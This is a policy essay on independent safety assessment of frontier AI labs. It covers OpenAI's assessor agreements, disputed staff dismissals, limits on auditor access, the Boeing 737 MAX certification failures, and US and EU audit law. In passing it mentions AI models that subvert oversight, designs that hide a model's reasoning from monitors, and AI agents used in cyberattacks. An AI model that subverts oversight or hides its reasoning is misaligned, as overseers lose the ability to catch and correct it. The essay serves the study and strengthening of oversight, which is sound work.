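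An evaluator whose parent company earns money by helping customers adopt a model has a reason to hope that the model is safe. Experiments with financial auditors suggest that even sincere people are biased towards the side they work for, so this is a concern even though Faculty's engineers may be both excellent and sincere. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The open letter's ban on other significant business is stricter, and Accenture doesn't appear to meet it. Faculty could still do useful work under Anthropic's direction, such as building tests, while an organisation with no stake in Claude's sales judges the results.

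### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan, and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo is testing the four claims about subversion.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment of the systems that monitor its models.
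- Transluce is examining the company's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analysing them during training.

METR's first task is the most open-ended. It can sample saved versions of the model, training records and reports from OpenAI's monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It might therefore discover a type of misbehaviour that OpenAI never thought to make a claim about, but only if it occurred in the training run OpenAI selected.

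Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, as Mowshowitz remarks. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may be very good at finding faults, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent judge, because it sells to AI developers and is partly owned by one.

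Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of what the new terms allow. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on the other claims. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
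| Payment | None for risk assessments, but free use of models | OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer every assessor payment, which some declined |
| What it may see | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see, with three main exceptions | Material relevant to the agreed claims, for certain models and periods |
| Whom it may talk to | Staff generally, with Anthropic's encouragement | Staff approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others |
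| What it may publish | Its findings, after narrowly defined redactions | Its findings, after redactions that may cover supporting evidence |
| Its defence against interference | It can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can't redact a finding just for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo might verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents one person's faulty memory from being published as fact. But if the logs for that week fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can publish the point only with OpenAI's confirmation.

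Critics mostly objected to restrictions on whom assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argued that employees "help you find your blind spots", but said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to them and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

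OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had signed the agreements voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord of 29 September, which calls for independent assessments but, according to RBC-Ukraine, has no clear instructions for carrying them out.

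The critics are right about the promise. Very few employees can discuss work only with approved colleagues and cannot read the company's messages. How much these restrictions matter depends on the question being investigated. Apollo can probably use the training records alone to learn a lot about whether training rewarded subversion. It is much less likely to hear about a fault that nobody has listed, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, unless someone who knows about it is free to mention it.

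### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and named the three as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

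The Journal's later account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a 1 September report in The Information that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face records.

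OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

OpenAI gave each of the three researchers it fired a different reason, by their accounts. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).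 Wang said she was dismissed over access to an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes its statement that the investigation found a breach beyond what the three described in their public letter. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

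Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not set out its evidence. Both sides may be partly right. A company has to investigate when its secrets appear in the press, and disappearing messages to a suspected recipient would worry an investigator. But the three say that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could have thought a conversation was part of the job while a security officer considered it a breach. People inside OpenAI had also disagreed about METR's access. Korbak had argued that METR might get too little, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

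The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whatever the reasons for them. Suppose ten people know about an undocumented fault, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the assessor's chance falls to 40%. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. His account is limited evidence because he is a party to the dispute, but at least some people at OpenAI have very likely become more cautious.

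Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this than OpenAI's with Apollo. Anthropic staff may share information unless it falls into a category the company has named, while OpenAI staff who aren't on the approved list need the company's involvement before saying anything substantive to Apollo. An employee with a small, unconfirmed worry might mention it to an assessor over lunch under Anthropic's rule, but would probably keep quiet under OpenAI's.

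Written rules would also protect the company, because it would be clear when somebody had broken them. They would be more convincing if the company also had to give a written reason for dismissing an assessor's main contact and have someone outside the management line, such as a board member, review it before the dismissal.

### Which limits do the companies' reasons justify?

Developers give three main reasons for restricting assessors: attackers might steal or misuse what the assessors learn, rivals might obtain trade secrets, and publishing methods that speed up AI research might help other companies move faster and so increase the danger. All three reasons are serious, but they justify some restrictions much better than others.

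An assessor loses little by not seeing customer data. To discover that contractors' chats were bypassing the filters, an assessor would have needed to know how many chats had arrived by each route and how many the filters had checked, without needing to read the chats.

Model architecture is a harder case because a design detail that a company wants to keep secret can also be a source of danger. Some new designs might let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning, which would make bad intentions harder to notice. Anthropic does not give even METR access to architecture details because it considers the risk of a leak high. That risk is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report and limit how many people see them, but a weaker reason to exclude every assessor. One or two could inspect the design in a secure room and publish only the answer to an agreed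 question, such as whether a new model writes down less of its reasoning than the last one.

According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed having their employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer makes sense when an assessor is handling secret designs, but would defeat the purpose of a private interview. The ban on working at two companies makes sense for individuals, who can't forget what they learned at Anthropic when they work at OpenAI. Applied to whole organisations, it would stop METR from assessing both companies, a serious loss when so few organisations are qualified. METR could instead reduce the risk of leaks by assigning a separate team to each company.

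Secrecy is a poor reason to let Apollo's researchers talk only to approved employees. The researchers will already see training data and unreleased models, so OpenAI evidently trusts them with secrets, and it could tell staff which subjects to avoid. The concern is stronger for Slack, which mixes safety discussions with everything else the company does, but OpenAI could open only the channels that deal with the models under assessment.

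Any of the three reasons can justify removing a particular detail from a report, but not changing the report's tone or hiding that something is missing. A redaction should also end when the reason for it no longer applies. In one of the contracts OpenAI excerpted in 2025, the duty of confidentiality ended two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stayed confidential for as long as they remained secret. Two years is a long time when a new model can appear within weeks of the last. A company could instead review each redaction every six months and publish whatever no longer needs protection.

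A public body could choose a developer's assessor while still protecting the developer's security and trade secrets. A developer has good reason to refuse an assessor that can't keep its computers secure or that also works for a rival. The public body could therefore list organisations that meet a security standard and assign one of them, after letting the developer object to any with a specific conflict of interest.

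## Who can act when a reviewer rejects a developer's claim?

Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on sale after METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. That was probably the right outcome, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. But Anthropic could have kept selling the model even if METR had thought it dangerous, because a reviewer can only give an opinion, and someone else has to act on it.

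The findings a person needs from a reviewer before acting depend on that person's powers. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the evidence for its safety was poor. A judge would normally want evidence that a product was dangerous or that its maker had broken the law. METR's review would have been enough for an official with Kelsey's powers, but no American official has such powers over AI models.

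### Managers and directors

A developer's managers can act fastest, by stopping a training run or cancelling a release, as OpenAI's managers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a reviewer who rejects a safety claim is usually asking the people who approved it to change their minds. If they sincerely believe the claim, they may decide that the reviewer has misunderstood the system, and they will sometimes be right because they know the system better.

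The board can overrule or replace managers, but directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from those managers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are also incorporated. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks or ignore clear warnings. In 2021 the judge let the case proceed, partly because Boeing's board had given no committee direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

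An AI reviewer can use this duty by sending its findings directly to the board, because directors who have read that a safety claim is unsupported can't later argue that they weren't told.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Miles Brundage, whose institute campaigns for AI audits, expects some of the pressure on developers to come from people with money at stake. He argues that business customers could demand an audit before buying, and that insurers could make one a condition of cover (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Both could act whenever a contract came up for renewal, without waiting for a new law.

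Insurers would mostly be protecting themselves, though. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, expects to pay out an average of $50,000 a year, which wouldn't justify insisting on a million-dollar audit. A 5% yearly chance of a $100 million hacking claim would cost the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so an audit that halved this risk would easily pay for itself. Insurers are therefore likely to demand better checks for common, moderate losses than for rare disasters, where most of the harm would fall on people with no policy.

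Courts usually act after the harm. In January 2021, almost two years after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal to defer prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, alleging that the company developed and tested models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

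A critical review could be valuable evidence in such a case, because it would show that the developer had been warned and went ahead anyway. Developers therefore have reason to take reviewers seriously, but also to avoid inviting them. Kahn reports Brundage's view that a developer listed on the stock market could face lawsuits for not hiring auditors, which would make going without a review riskier.

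### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A regulator can stop a product before it hurts anyone, if the law allows. The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX. Airlines could not carry passengers in the plane until the FAA had certified its design, and the agency could ground it afterwards.

The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the MAX project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

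The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

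Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had come to approve this design:

- The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, raising the distance it could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. FAA flight-test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers said they had not.
- A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.
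- A committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an MCAS failure within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- The same committee obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

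The FAA was also slow to use its power after it learned of the danger. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

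Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who check designs on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates certain critical features. The agency took over the final inspection of each new MAX, though in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work in alternate weeks. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit was better but that retaliation was still possible, for instance through pay.

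Delegation had seemed to work well for years. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best, and the FAA would have certified designs much more slowly without them. Between February 2009 and the first MAX crash, accidents on US passenger airlines killed only one passenger. With so few deaths, FAA staff had little reason to notice how much of their judgement about a new system came from Boeing.

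An AI regulator would probably start with even fewer specialists relative to its task. If it relied on developers' test results, it could fail to learn that a release should be halted, even if it had the power to halt it. Giving it a few dozen people who can run their own tests might therefore matter as much as giving it the power to ban a model.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American law on frontier AI comes mostly from three states, and only Illinois has made outside audits compulsory.

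| Rule | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who picks the checker | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Publication, and possible fines if the developer broke the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | No set consequence |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants a check | Nothing automatic, but courts may consider an audit |
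| EU AI Act | Not in every case | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The Commission can require fixes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | Possible daily fines for violations |
| White House accord | Promised, but not by law | Presumably the developer | No legal consequence |

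Illinois's SB 315 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. A developer's auditor must understand frontier AI safety and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

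Like any compliance review, the audit could miss a developer's honest mistake about how dangerous a model is. Even if the auditor thinks a safety claim is false, the attorney general can seek a fine only if the developer has broken the law. The audit could still help by checking that safeguards are running, depending on how auditors interpret their duty to examine internal controls.

*New York.* The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's SB 53 and the Illinois law in its definitions and structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a common regulatory template. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but New York and California don't require anyone outside the company to check the published account.

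*California.* Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without forcing any developer to hire one. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the terms can't depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors who break AB 1405's independence rules can lose their registration.

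Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should go further, and the state released the experts' report in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report proposes compulsory outside testing, to state standards, throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license auditors and consider having officials assign them, as researchers did in the Gujarat experiment.

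Under California's proposals, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

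*European Union.* The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have it recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

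The Act doesn't require outside evaluation of every such model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions when a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few evaluators exist.

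Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether they were reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

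The verifier would have to judge the safeguards as well as whether the developer had followed its own rules. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that power, a developer might receive a damning report and carry on unchanged for months.

The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit duties, but that Trahan's office has outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws. That change could decide whether California can go ahead with its plan. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports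 that OpenAI supports compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, an agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promise might face embarrassment or the president's displeasure, which could put strong pressure on it, but only while he cared about the accord.

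### The case for leaving review voluntary

Voluntary review can begin quickly. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR about a month after Amodei called for embedded evaluators. In Illinois, by contrast, the audit requirement for developers starts almost 18 months after the signing of SB 315. A voluntary agreement is also easier to change when a test no longer suits a model, whereas legislators may need years to correct a bad definition.

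Staff may share more with a reviewer they have invited. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. METR's access at Anthropic fits his argument, since Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR although no law requires it to.

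Voluntary review has two weaknesses that willing staff can't fix: a developer can refuse a reviewer, and reviewers who want to return have a reason to avoid offending the developer. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

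Compulsion alone wouldn't solve the reviewer's problem. The Foundation for American Innovation supports letting developers choose among competing verifiers, because no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the government could revoke a careless verifier's licence. But developers might also avoid verifiers known to be strict. The threat of decertification didn't stop auditors in Gujarat from inventing pollution readings, so somebody would also have to repeat some of the verifiers' work.

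The best arrangement is probably a compulsory check by an assessor whom the developer doesn't choose, with developers free to invite more reviewers. Aviation has a way to encourage people to report mistakes within a compulsory system. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Pilots still face compulsory tests and inspections. An AI regulator could similarly be more lenient with a developer that promptly reported a safeguard it had mistakenly left off, while still requiring it to fix the fault and tell its auditor.

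### When a certificate protects the developer

A favourable review can also make it harder to hold a developer responsible. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, and he and his wife sued its maker, Medtronic. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's approval of the device before it went on sale barred their main claims under state law, which largely protected Medtronic from having to pay for the injury.

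An earlier version of SB 813 included a legal presumption that could have shielded developers of certified models in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm.

A certificate that removed all liability could also remove a developer's financial reason to test further. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. A further safety test costs $3 million and would halve the risk, saving $5 million on average, so the developer has a financial reason to run it. If the certificate removed all liability, the test would save the developer nothing. If courts merely treated the certificate as evidence of care, and this cut the expected damages by 30%, the test would still save $3.5 million, more than it costs.

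Some protection may be reasonable, because a developer that gains nothing from a voluntary audit has less reason to pay for one. But a court should ask what the auditor tested. An audit showing that a developer followed its own safety framework would be poor evidence that it took care over a danger the framework didn't mention.
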